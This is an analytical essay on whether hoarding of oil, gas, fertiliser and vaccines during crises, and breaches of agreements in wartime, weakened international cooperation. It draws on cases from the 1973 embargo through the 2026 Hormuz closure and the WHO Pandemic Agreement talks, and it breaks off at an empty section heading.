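In October 1973, during Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, which they saw as Israel's supporters. This was coercion rather than hoarding, since the producers had no shortage of oil and wanted other governments to change their policies.

During the 1973 oil embargo, consuming countries hoarded oil. The British prime minister, Edward Heath, pressed BP to put Britain first, but the company refused. Britain and France were reluctant to share oil openly with the Dutch because they hoped to stay on good terms with the Arab states. In the end, the oil companies shared out the supply by sending non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries and Arab oil elsewhere, so that every importer lost a roughly similar share.

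In November 1974, sixteen oil-consuming countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) so that governments would share oil under agreed rules in the next shortage. France did not join until 1992. Each member that imports oil must hold stocks, now equal to at least 90 days of its net imports. The founding treaty also contains a formula for sharing oil when the group, or a single member, loses at least 7 per cent of its normal supply.

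Suppose the group has two members, A and B, which each use 100 barrels of oil a day, and A loses 20 barrels of its daily supply. The group has lost 10 per cent of its supply, so the formula applies. Each member first cuts its consumption by 7 per cent, to 93 barrels. Together they now need 186 barrels and have 180, so if their stock obligations are equal, each draws 3 barrels from its reserves. Each is then entitled to 90 barrels of the incoming oil. A has only 80 and B has 100, so B must send A 10 barrels a day.

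The rule requires a government to send oil abroad during a shortage, when its own drivers want it, and the members have never put it fully into operation. Instead, they have relied on a looser arrangement in which they all sell some of their stocks at the same time. Before the war with Iran, they had done this in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022, according to the IEA (2026). A joint release lowers the price for everyone, but the oil goes to whoever can pay for it.

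### Europe's gas shortage of 2022

Russia cut most of its pipeline gas to the European Union during 2022 to weaken European support for Ukraine. In July the EU's governments agreed to aim for a 15 per cent cut in gas use over the winter. They had already agreed to fill their underground stores to at least 80 per cent by November, and reached about 95 per cent. Hungary announced curbs on energy exports, but gas kept flowing between member states. The EU's internal response was one of the better examples of cooperation during a shortage.

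To replace Russian gas, European companies bought liquefied natural gas (LNG), which travels by ship, at prices that poorer countries, including some in Asia, could not match. In July 2022 Pakistan tried to buy ten cargoes and received no offers. Filling stores for the winter is prudent, but these purchases left other countries with less gas. Counts of export restrictions do not include this kind of hoarding because it happens through imports.

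### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz soon nearly stopped. A fifth of the world's oil, a third of its fertiliser and 9 per cent of its aluminium normally pass through the strait, and more than 80 per cent of the crude oil and LNG goes to Asia, according to Heerman and Wessel. The Philippines put government offices on a four-day week. *Toward Active Custodianship of the WTO* (Evenett, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bangladesh cut supplies to petrol stations for four hours a day.

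Governments restricted exports quickly, but some restrictions were much stricter than others. China ordered a ban on refined fuel exports on 12 March, according to OPIS's *FACTBOX*. In late March Thailand banned exports of gasoline, diesel, jet fuel and cooking gas, but allowed limited amounts to go to Laos, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore and Vietnam. India taxed exports of diesel and jet fuel and adjusted the rates as prices moved. South Korea capped exports of refined products at the previous year's level, which has little effect on regular customers unless they need more than usual.

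The number of export barriers doubled between April and June, but the number of countries imposing them hardly changed. Using a monitor run by Global Trade Alert, a group that tracks trade policy, Evenett and colleagues counted 24 barriers in 17 countries by 8 April. Angeles and Sancho (2026), in *Chokepoint*, the same group's tracker, counted 48 in 18 countries by 18 June. India alone accounts for 12 of the 48, so much of the growth may have come from governments adjusting or adding to restrictions they already had. Heerman and Wessel counted more narrowly and found 26 restrictions, 21 of them on energy, in 13 countries.

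Any list of countries with export barriers is probably incomplete. Angeles and Sancho omit Kuwait, although it temporarily banned exports of rice, cooking oil and wheat flour, according to CSIS's *Subsidies, Stockpiles, and Shortages*. Some governments also told producers to stop exporting without announcing a ban, and only industry sources and diplomats confirmed the orders. Evenett and colleagues consider these hidden bans especially damaging, because importers who suspect them may start to protect themselves against bans that do not exist.

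Of the 207 trade measures in the June count, 94 were domestic subsidies, which governments used to shield their citizens. These were almost twice as common as export barriers, which made up less than a quarter of the total. Subsidies cause less offence abroad than export barriers, although both push up world prices.

The closure cut off 45 per cent of the world's sulphur exports and about a third of its traded urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, just as farmers in the northern hemisphere were about to apply nitrogen. Urea prices rose by more than 40 per cent within six weeks and had doubled within a few months. China banned exports of certain fertilisers, and both China and Turkey restricted sulphuric acid, which fertiliser makers need. IFDC's *Fertilizer Policies Matter as Much as Fertilizer Supplies* (2026) describes IFPRI modelling which suggests that further restrictions by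 large suppliers could raise prices substantially, and that lifting existing ones would calm the market much faster. Several of those suppliers already had export controls before the war, so part of the problem was ordinary policy rather than a response to the emergency.

There were few restrictions on food itself. Kuwait imposed its ban as a precaution because it could no longer count on its own imports. Qatar, which imports 90 per cent of its food, faced the same problem and flew in grain and fresh produce from three continents. That kept price rises to between 5 and 10 per cent, but only rich countries can afford to do this.

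### The release of oil stocks

The day before China's ban, the IEA's 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil from their emergency stocks. That was more than double the 183 million they released in 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026). Pakistan Today's *32 nations agree to release record 400 million barrels of oil* (2026) estimated that the release would cover only about 20 days of the lost supply, and oil prices rose by nearly 5 per cent on the day of the announcement.

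Members then offered slightly more than they had promised. According to the IEA, their contributions totalled 426 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States and 80 million from Japan. Japan's share is the more striking because it depends on the Gulf for most of its oil and had good reason to keep its reserves. Canada and Mexico contributed by pumping more oil. These countries accepted a risk for a common benefit when the previous section's model of two trading states would predict hoarding. A standing organisation and decades of practice probably made this easier, and each member could see that the others were contributing too.

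The IEA's head, Fatih Birol, said that some countries were adding to their oil stockpiles while others were emptying theirs, according to Evenett and colleagues. In effect, part of the released oil was moving from one government's stocks to another's.

China's refiners drew on the country's large crude oil reserves and bought less abroad. China's crude imports fell in June to nearly a ten-year low, according to OPIS. China was therefore keeping diesel from other countries while leaving more crude for them to buy. The extra crude may have mattered more than the lost diesel to countries with their own refineries, but countries that import refined diesel could not use crude in its place.

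The IEA's release had a similar weakness. It eased the shortage of crude more than the shortage of diesel and jet fuel, because about 300 million of the 426 million barrels were crude. Gulf producers had also exported 3.3 million barrels a day of refined products in 2025, according to the IEA's March *Oil Market Report* (2026), and the war had shut more than 3 million barrels a day of refining capacity in the region. The sharpest quarrels later broke out over diesel.

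### After the strait closed again

In mid-June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war, and the strait reopened, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Hormuz Strait Reopens* (2026). Prices fell steeply. India cut its export tax on diesel from 14 rupees a litre to 8.50, and China allowed state-owned refiners and one private company to resume shipments.

The peace lasted a few weeks before the strait was effectively closed again in early July. Oil briefly reached $105 a barrel on 23 July. Gulf exports fell from 20 million barrels a day at the start of July to about 12 million later that month, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for August. By the end of July, the world's known oil stocks were 410 million barrels lower than before the war.

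China had closed its fuel exports earlier, but in July it kept relaxing the restrictions despite scarcity on the world market, though it did ban exports of helium, which chipmakers need. Chinese demand for gasoline and diesel had fallen more than 10 per cent below the previous year's, because fuel was expensive and electric cars were spreading, so refiners had some to spare. Beijing seems to have based its decision on supply at home, which suggests that scarcity on the world market is not enough on its own to make states hoard.

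Russia banned diesel exports on 8 July after Ukrainian drones struck its largest refineries, a cause unrelated to Hormuz. Russia had supplied about 11 per cent of the world's seaborne diesel in 2025, second only to the United States, and its ban set off price spikes in Europe and America, according to South China Morning Post's *Russia’s diesel export ban deals new shock to strained energy market* (2026). Six days later Kyrgyzstan, which gets most of its fuel from Russia, banned its own exports of gasoline, diesel and oil. Kazakhstan planned to extend its ban on gasoline and diesel exports to May 2027, also because Russian supplies had stopped. The link between one country's ban and another's is unusually clear in these two cases.

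Diesel exports from Russia, the Middle East and Asia were 1.3 million barrels a day lower in July than a year earlier, a loss equal to about 20 per cent of world seaborne trade in diesel. The equivalent loss for jet fuel was 34 per cent. Damaged refineries, blocked shipping and deliberate bans all contributed to these losses, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Hoarding does not explain all of the losses, since Russia would have had less diesel to sell even without a ban.

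The United States, the largest exporter, kept exporting. Its exports of refined products rose by 700,000 barrels a day, which made up for a small part of the loss. But *Leaders scramble to curb rising fuel prices* (Rao, 2026) reports that record prices became a political problem before the November midterm elections, and that in September President Trump said he supported a ban on diesel exports. The ultimatum to Europe and the G7's release of stocks followed at the start of October. The release was to run over four months, with a large amount of diesel in the first 20 days, according to *G-7 countries agree on release of diesel and oil stocks* (The Straits Times, 2026).

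Later that month Trump and President Putin agreed that Russia would supply diesel to the United States, and an energy ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine was announced alongside the deal. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Russia Extends Diesel Export Ban Until Year End* (2026) reports that Russia kept its general ban but gave selected companies export quotas, partly to meet this commitment. Sources expected the quotas to rise from 0.5 million tonnes in October to 2 million in November. Enerdata's *Russia prolongs diesel export restrictions until January 2027* (2026) reports that a decree then extended the ban to 31 January 2027, with more exemptions to follow.

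The two episodes show that a shortage can give exporters bargaining power. Washington got a release of European stocks by threatening a ban it never imposed, and Moscow could choose which customers to supply. The ceasefire is the closest evidence in the 2026 record for the rival hypothesis that a crisis brings states together. Fuel prices had given Trump a reason to want fewer attacks on Russian refineries, and Rao reported in September that Trump had pressed Ukraine's leader to stop them. The ceasefire may not last and covers only energy, but it let refineries recover, and their utilisation rose by 25 per cent during October.

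### Who kept exporting, and what it cost to stop

Most states did not restrict exports in any of these emergencies. Global Trade Alert's June list of countries with export barriers had 18 entries, while the WTO has 166 members, although many of the others had no fuel or fertiliser to sell. Japan, Singapore, the Netherlands and Canada all trade large amounts of energy or fuel and are not on the list. The picture is less reassuring when measured by trade instead of the number of governments, because China, India, Russia and South Korea, all large fuel exporters, are on the list.

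Some governments restrict exports repeatedly. India restricted exports of rice in 2007, wheat in 2022 and fuel in 2026. Russia banned grain exports in 2010 and had restricted gasoline exports several times in the years before the Iran war. China controls its fuel exports by quota even in normal years. Part of what looks like a reaction to crisis is therefore a habit of particular governments, which weakens the claim that shortage itself makes states hoard. The timing still supports a weaker version of that claim, because Thailand and South Korea acted within weeks of the shock, and China and India loosened their controls when their own supplies or world prices improved.

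Importers rarely punished the states that had restricted exports. India ended its rice ban in 2011 and was the world's largest rice exporter a year later. In 2026 Russia went from banning diesel exports to a supply agreement with the United States in about three months. Countries that need fuel have little to gain from quarrelling with a supplier that may soon sell to them again. Angeles and Sancho list 31 import barriers, 13 of them Mexican, but these were mostly tariffs and licences on fuel, fertiliser, plastics and gold, and they do not look like retaliation. The WTO gave no collective response either, and in April Evenett and colleagues described it as "silent" for the third supply crisis in six years.

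Importers have responded to food and energy emergencies by trying to rely less on the market. After the United States briefly embargoed soybeans in 1973, Japan helped to pay for soybean farming in Brazil. The Philippines made self-sufficiency in rice a national goal after 2008, and Pakistan's energy minister announced in early 2023 that the country would turn to domestic coal instead of imported gas. Heerman and Wessel expect the Iran war to push more governments towards larger stockpiles and subsidised domestic production, a forecast that the earlier cases make plausible. Such a shift would be a real loss of trust, and a costly one for poor importers. But these responses all concern food and energy, and none of these countries is known to have withdrawn from an arms control or health agreement because a supplier had let it down.

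A few governments have tried to rebuild that trust by treaty. In 2026, New Zealand and Singapore signed an agreement not to use the WTO's shortage exception against each other for a list of essential goods, though they are among the countries least likely to need such a promise. Heerman and Wessel think these promises work best between countries that already share security interests, and that they need some penalty for breach, because domestic pressure to ban exports is greatest during a shortage, when the promise applies.

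Oil supply had largely recovered by November, although the war was unresolved and attacks on tankers continued. Tankers were crossing the strait with their tracking signals off. OPEC+, the group of major oil producers that includes Saudi Arabia and Russia, pumped 97 per cent of its pre-war volume in October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026), and the IEA expected supply to exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter. World stocks grew by 52 million barrels in October, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Diesel was slower to recover. IEA members were still due to supply 71 million barrels of the oil they had pledged in March, including 15 million barrels of diesel, by the end of February 2027. Brent crude, the international benchmark, still cost about $96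 a barrel.

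## Did vaccine hoarding weaken cooperation against pandemics?

Vaccine hoarding has weakened cooperation against pandemics, but less than many people feared in 2021. Countries that went without vaccines no longer accept promises of goodwill, which has helped delay a treaty that most governments say they want. But these countries have kept reporting outbreaks and sharing data on new viruses. This sharing also matters to the countries that bought up the vaccines, because companies need virus samples or data from abroad to make vaccines.

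### Indonesia's flu samples

For about fifty years, countries had sent flu viruses to a network of laboratories, run through the World Health Organization (WHO), that tracked how the viruses were changing and helped prepare vaccines. In 2005 and 2006, a bird flu called H5N1 was killing more than half of the people known to have caught it. Governments rushed to stockpile antiviral drugs and vaccines, but there were not enough to meet demand. Indonesia, which had reported more human cases and deaths than any other country, stopped sending samples at the end of 2006.

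The trigger was reportedly news that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain (Fidler, 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). WHO acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without asking the countries that supplied them. Western companies then offered Indonesia the new vaccines at commercial prices, which its officials said a country of more than 220 million people could not afford.

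Indonesia was probably not breaking any law at first, because no treaty obliged it to send samples. It based its claim to own the viruses on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over the genetic resources on their territory. Fidler thought this a poor fit, since the convention protects plants and animals that a country has conserved, while everyone wanted to wipe out the flu virus. The United States argued that WHO's revised health regulations, which came into force in June 2007, required countries to share samples without conditions. But the regulations mention only "public health information", and a virus sample may not count as information.

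Elbe (2010), in *Haggling over viruses*, argues that the rush for scarce drugs and vaccines contributed to the dispute in two ways. It showed poorer countries that they would be the last to get them in a pandemic, and it made Indonesia's virus samples valuable enough to bargain with. He also reports that some Indonesian officials thought the health minister was distracting the public from her failures, or that she knew standing up to the West would be popular. Elbe concludes that no single cause explains the dispute.

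Indonesia acted on what it expected the rich countries to do, before they had broken any promise to it. States in the earlier trade model similarly stop cooperating because they expect a shortage. Indonesia's method also resembles Eyal's third mechanism, in which a needy state withholds help with a shared goal until a stronger state meets its demand.

Indonesia withheld H5N1 samples for most of 2007 and resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. In the meantime, foreign laboratories could not properly track the virus in the country where it was killing the most people. If the virus had begun to spread easily between people there, the laboratories might have found out late.

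The negotiations that followed produced the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Countries share flu viruses through the WHO network, and companies that use the network's materials sign contracts promising WHO a percentage of the vaccines or antivirals they make during the next flu pandemic, delivered as they are produced. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 such agreements, covering about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, and $350 million in payments from industry. The crisis therefore led to a new institution, as the rival hypothesis predicts. No flu pandemic has yet tested whether the companies can deliver.

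### The flu pandemic of 2009

H1N1, a different flu virus, caused a pandemic during those negotiations. Rich countries had already signed contracts giving them first claim on most of the vaccine the world could make. Exporting countries also supplied themselves first. Australia had its manufacturer, CSL, fill the domestic order before shipping vaccine to the United States, and Canada had first claim on vaccine from a factory in Quebec.

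In September 2009 the United States promised to donate a tenth of its vaccine, and eight other countries promised to donate some of theirs. In late October, with supplies running behind schedule, the American health secretary said that Americans at high risk would come first. WHO eventually sent 78 million doses to 77 countries, out of roughly 200 million that governments and companies had pledged. The first doses arrived in January 2010, after the main wave had passed in much of the northern hemisphere.

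Poorer countries signed up to the flu framework sixteen months later, even though the hoarding had given them a reason to leave the talks. The pandemic had turned out milder than governments feared, so the vaccine delay caused fewer deaths than it might have. Still, hoarding did not prevent the next agreement on the same subject, and it may have strengthened the case for one.

### COVID-19

Protective equipment ran short first. Germany banned exports of masks and gloves on 4 March 2020, while Italy, then the worst-hit country in Europe, was asking its neighbours for supplies. By late April the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that had banned or limited exports of medical goods.

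Restrictions on vaccine exports began in early 2021. AstraZeneca had told the European Union that it would deliver far fewer doses than planned, and on 30 January the EU began requiring companies that had contracts with it to get permission to export vaccines. The European Commission's first draft would have used an emergency clause in the Brexit settlement to stop vaccines reaching Britain through Northern Ireland. The Commission dropped that provision within hours, after protests from London, Dublin and Belfast, but unionists who wanted to scrap the settlement's Northern Ireland terms cited the episode for months. The vaccine shortage had thus caused a small dispute over an arrangement meant to protect peace.

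On 4 March Italy used the new rules to block 250,000 AstraZeneca doses bound for Australia, the only export that the EU formally refused under the scheme. Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, asked the Commission to review the decision but said he understood it, since hundreds of Italians were dying each day. Australia had few cases and was about to produce its own vaccine, which made the decision easier to forgive.

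The EU was exporting tens of millions of doses at the time, while the United States and Britain kept nearly everything they made. They did this mainly through purchase contracts and, in the United States, a law that gives government orders priority. The EU drew more criticism for its single refusal because it had announced a rule and used it publicly. Resentment may therefore be a poor guide to how much a state withheld.

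India's export halt did much more damage. The Serum Institute of India was to be the main early supplier to COVAX, the vaccine-sharing scheme, and India had sent more than 60 million doses abroad by late March 2021. Then its own cases surged, and it stopped nearly all exports until the autumn. Bangladesh had bought 30 million doses but had received only 7 million, so it ran short of second doses and turned to China.

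COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth dose on 15 January 2022, when about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose and rich countries were giving boosters. Hoarding explains only part of this shortfall, because COVAX also received its funding late and some vaccines it had ordered were slow to win approval. *Europe is Blocking Health Equity*, an opinion article in Health Policy Watch, says late and unequal access may have caused more than a million deaths.

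Leaders seem to have assumed that voters demanded hoarding. Colombatto, Everett and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in seven experiments with 4,215 adults, reported in *Vaccine Nationalism Counterintuitively Erodes Public Trust in Leaders*. Participants in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, which all had large vaccine surpluses, trusted leaders who shared doses abroad more than leaders who kept them at home. Even the more nationalistic participants did so. The result held for other diseases and for behaviour as well as stated opinions. Civil servants had wrongly predicted that people would put more trust in leaders who kept doses at home.

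If officials misjudge voters in this way, governments may hoard more than domestic politics requires. But giving away surplus doses is easier than giving away doses that voters' parents are still waiting for, as many were in February 2021. The experiments also measured citizens' trust in their own leaders, so they cannot show whether sharing wins other countries' trust.

### The prediction and the treaty

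Thomas Bollyky and Chad Bown predicted much of this in *The Tragedy of Vaccine Nationalism*, which Foreign Affairs published in July 2020, before any Western vaccine had finished its trials. They expected countries without vaccines to look for any leverage they could find and to resent the hoarders intensely. They wrote that this resentment would endanger the cooperation needed against future outbreaks, climate change and nuclear proliferation.

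The WHO Pandemic Agreement is the best test of whether vaccine hoarding weakened cooperation against pandemics. Governments agreed to negotiate it in December 2021, during the vaccine shortage. By September 2023, anger over hoarding had spread into the talks, according to Stickings (2023) in *Rifts over Covid vaccines could derail new pandemic treaty*. Governments still adopted the agreement in May 2025. In the preamble, the parties say they are "deeply concerned" by the inequities that delayed access to COVID-19 products (WHO, 2025).

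In the committee vote before adoption, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The abstainers included Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Russia and Israel. Paraguay and Jamaica, which had struggled to get vaccines, also abstained, but such countries were not the main abstainers.

Countries cannot sign the agreement until it has an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), which negotiators had left out so that they could finish the rest. The annex is meant to settle how countries share dangerous viruses and bacteria, and what they receive in return. Negotiators missed their first deadline, and WHO (2026) announced that on 1 May 2026 they agreed to ask for up to another year. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, granted the extension later that month.

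The agreement's direct rules against hoarding are weak. The parties "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary, according to the full text in "The World and Japan" Database (2025). Each party also "should avoid" national stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed its expected needs. A government could defend almost every vaccine restriction of 2021 under that wording.

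Negotiators tried to get round this by having WHO sign contracts with manufacturers. In a pandemic emergency, each participating company is to offer WHO 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them, at least half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. The world made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, so if every company had taken part, WHO would have had about 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX delivered. But a contract with a company does not bind the country where its factory is located. COVAX's agreement with the Serum Institute was little help once India stopped exports.

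### What the annex has to settle

**Contracts.** Article 12 requires terms that "provide legal certainty". In December 2025, 80 developing countries proposed standard contracts that every user of the shared material would have to accept, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports them. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need for Binding Contracts with Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU opposes such contracts and that its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia, now speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to. The decision to extend the talks partly met the developing countries' demands by requiring negotiators to agree on developing binding contracts. The content of those contracts is still undecided.

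**Tracking users.** Companies can often design a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence without handling the virus, so control over samples alone is worth less than it was in 2007. Article 12 calls for both traceability and open access to data, two aims that are in tension. The African Group wants every user to register and accept conditions, according to Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026). Under the group's "federated" model, the data would stay with countries or regions, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before seeing them. Germany, Norway and Switzerland want to keep anonymous access, according to a Third World Network researcher quoted in RTÉ's *Final talks begin on missing piece for pandemic treaty* (2026). The EU favours a "hybrid" system, in which each country could choose between open databases and ones that require registration.

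The 20 per cent share applies only in a pandemic emergency, but poorer countries mostly face smaller outbreaks. RTÉ quotes Olena Zarytska of Doctors Without Borders as saying that samples from African Ebola patients had led to treatments that were scarce in Africa while the United States held stockpiles. The agreement promises only "options" for access in such emergencies. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* reports that the EU has begun to accept some structured sharing in these cases and describes this as a possible basis for compromise.

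**The duty to report.** Many countries, most of them rich, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, and then to share samples on request. Others want to assess the risk first, because a laboratory may find a new virus in remote wildlife that threatens nobody yet. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), another Third World Network report, quotes a developing-country delegate as saying that unless rich countries accepted contracts and shared benefits at an early stage, "we will not be able to take obligations" to share. Negotiators also disagree over whether the list of covered pathogens should be complete or open-ended.

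**Money.** Some countries want users to pay only for running the system. Others want payments to rise with the commercial value of the products.

The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without agreement. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March, and hope to finish in time for the Assembly in May 2027.

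### How much of the delay comes from hoarding?

Negotiators bring up the vaccine shortage. Cullinan's *Pandemic Agreement Talks Get Five More Negotiating Days* (2026) reports that in March 2026 one African country after another said it would not allow a repeat of the inequity of COVID-19. In April, WHO's chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, said developing countries mistrusted the arrangement because they feared handing over viruses with no guarantee of vaccines. Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns to Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports that in November Indonesia said no country wanted its response to the next pandemic to depend on charity, and Algeria warned that a system with firm rules on access and loose rules on benefits would not earn trust.

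Diplomats have an obvious reason to mention past wrongs when they want better terms, and governments were claiming rights over their viruses before COVID-19. Indonesia did so in 2007. In 2016, Brazil's laws on genetic resources held up foreign access to Zika samples, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, when there was no Zika vaccine to hoard. Governments would very likely have made such claims even if rich countries had shared COVID-19 vaccines generously.

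The alliances in the talks do not match who hoarded from whom, either. India, whose export halt left its neighbours short of vaccines, spoke in November for WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes Bangladesh. Nepal had spoken for the same region in September, although in 2021 it had waited months for a million doses it had bought from India's Serum Institute. These countries seem to care more about their shared interest in future vaccines than about past failures to deliver them.

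Commercial interests explain much of the resistance on the other side. Briand said some countries doubted whether drug companies would take part without a guaranteed return on their investment. Europe has a large pharmaceutical industry, and binding contracts would cost the industry money and limit its freedom. There is also a public-health argument for open access, because registration could slow scientists down in an emergency. A Western diplomat told RTÉ that some developing countries were making excessive demands and that "the blame is shared".

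The United States began to leave WHO in January 2025 and completed its withdrawal a year later. It is not taking part in the negotiations, so it cannot be blocking the annex directly, but its absence makes the promise of vaccines less valuable because the American government could stop factories in the country from exporting them. By late April 2026 it had also signed nearly three dozen bilateral deals, under which countries would share samples and data with it in return for health aid. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute, writing in Health Policy Watch, thinks such deals could weaken the common system by giving countries an alternative.

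Negotiations on this subject are also usually slow. The Nagoya Protocol, the main treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, took about six years from mandate to adoption, and the flu framework, which covers a single type of virus, took four. If negotiators finish the annex in May 2027, the whole Pandemic Agreement will have taken about five and a half years, which is no slower than usual even though it covers far more than the flu framework.

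Distrust and commercial interest reinforce each other, so nobody can say exactly how much of the delay each caused. Poorer countries insist on contracts because they no longer believe in goodwill, and richer ones resist because contracts are costly. Without the hoarding of 2021, poorer countries would probably still have asked for a share of vaccines but might have settled for a looser promise. That might have saved most of the two years that the annex will have taken by May 2027. This is a guess, but a delay of that size would fit the record better than a breakdown in cooperation.

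### Sharing without a treaty

Countries have continued to share outbreak data in the meantime. South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, within days of detecting it, while much of Africa was still waiting for vaccines. Other governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa, which gave South Africa a second grievance. In 2026, researchers in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo openly published genetic sequences of the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola, though with restrictions on their use, while Swiss-based researchers released a hantavirus sequence without restrictions. The African researchers may have been somewhat wary of who would profit, but they still made the data available.

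Governments also agreed in 2024 to strengthen the International Health Regulations, which already require them to report serious outbreaks to WHO. The changes took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them. None of this suggests that the states that went without vaccines have generally refused to cooperate.

The regulations still do not expressly require countries to send virus samples, a weakness that Indonesia found in 2006, and a government can stop sharing them overnight. In a fast pandemic, whether natural or engineered, a few weeks' delay could let the disease spread widely before anyone had begun work on a vaccine. A government that expects to receive that vaccine last has more reason to bargain during those weeks, and the annex is meant to remove that reason before the next emergency.

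## Which agreements survived war, and which did not?

War gives governments a stronger reason to break agreements than a shortage of vaccines or diesel does, because breaking one may save the country, and a government that could fall within months gives little weight to next year's cooperation. Some agreements have still survived wars. Britain and Germany never used poison gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War, and India and Pakistan kept sharing the Indus rivers through three wars.

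Wartime enemies have almost no trust left to lose, so a limit on how they fight can last only if each side still expects to gain from it. Allies, by contrast, have a common enemy, which gives each of them a selfish reason to keep the others fed and armed. Sharing between wartime allies is therefore weaker evidence of how countries would behave in peacetime shortages than it first appears.

### Submarines, bombs and gas

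Between the world wars, governments singled out three kinds of warfare as barbaric: submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. Britain and Germany had promised restraint in all three when they entered the Second World War in 1939. In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro asked why they kept only the promise about gas.

The rules for submarines were the first to break down. The London Protocol of 1936 barred submarines from sinking merchant ships without first providing for the safety of the people on board. Hitler ordered his navy to obey because he hoped to avoid a long fight with Britain and keep America out. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the passenger liner Athenia, killing 112 people. The submarine's captain said he had taken the liner for an armed cruiser, although the evening was clear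 and he had come within about 800 yards. Britain called the sinking deliberate and introduced defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the protocol. German submariners then used those measures to argue for dropping the rules, and by October Germany was largely ignoring the protocol in its attacks on British shipping.

The limits on bombing lasted until the following summer. British bombers hit the German town of Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by accident, and London approved a wider campaign on 15 May. Germany did not retaliate in kind. On 24 August twelve German bombers overshot their targets east of London and hit the capital instead, killing four people. Churchill sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin the next day, and a chain of reprisals followed. (Historians still argue over whether Germany had already broken the limits at Warsaw and Rotterdam, or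 whether those were defended cities and so legitimate targets.)

Both sides had just as many excuses to use gas. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas and killed several Germans, but the German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs, and gas drifted over the town. The Allies covered up the incident, and when they could no longer keep it secret, they repeated that they would not use gas first. At Anzio a German shell set off an Allied gas store, and the cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander sent word that it was an accident, and his German counterpart believed him.

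Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, explains the difference by what each armed service believed about the right way to fight. German submarine crews had trained to hunt merchant ships. The Royal Navy prized battleships and thought so little of submarines that it never prepared them to attack trade. In December 1939 a British submarine found the German liner Bremen within easy range and surfaced to order it to stop, as the law required for merchant ships, even though the Bremen was carrying troops and was a lawful target. The Royal Air Force was built around bombing the enemy's homeland, and the German air force around helping the army. Neither army wanted to use gas, because it slowed the fast attacks that German generals planned, and British officers remembered it as a nuisance that had brought civilian chemists onto the battlefield.

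On this account, an armed service that likes a weapon treats the other side's accident as an attack, and a service that dislikes it lets the accident pass. Legro tests the idea against three rivals in seven episodes:

- *Friction*, the confusion of battle, makes accidents and escalation likely wherever fighting is intense and information poor.
- The *security dilemma*, in which each side fears that the other will strike first, makes escalation likely where surprise brings a large advantage.
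- Traditional organisation theory holds that all armed forces press to use whatever they have prepared.

In Legro's own scoring, military culture predicts all seven outcomes. Organisation theory predicts three, and friction and the security dilemma predict two each, if his question marks count as misses.

Legro tested his own theory, so its perfect score deserves some suspicion. He took his evidence about military cultures largely from doctrine, training and equipment that predated the incidents, which makes the argument less circular than it might have been. But the test is small, with only seven episodes from one war, all involving the same two countries.

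Fear of retaliation in kind explains nearly as much as Legro's account, and more simply. Both sides had gas and neither could be sure of coming out ahead, so both held back. The British surface fleet had swept most German merchant ships from the sea early in the war, so Britain had few left to sink in reply to submarine attacks. Japan used gas in China, which could not answer in kind. Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, and they could not retaliate. This explanation fails for bombing, since Britain and Germany could each bomb the other's cities and did. Legro's account does better there because it explains why Germany ignored the first raids on its territory and Britain seized on an accidental one.

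Even in a total war, serious breaches of two agreements did not lead Germany and Britain to break a third. Germany had abandoned the submarine rules by the end of 1939, and both countries were bombing cities by the end of 1940, yet both kept their promise not to use gas until the war ended in 1945. If either government concluded that an enemy who broke one promise would break them all, it still saw no reason to use gas.

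### A century of wars

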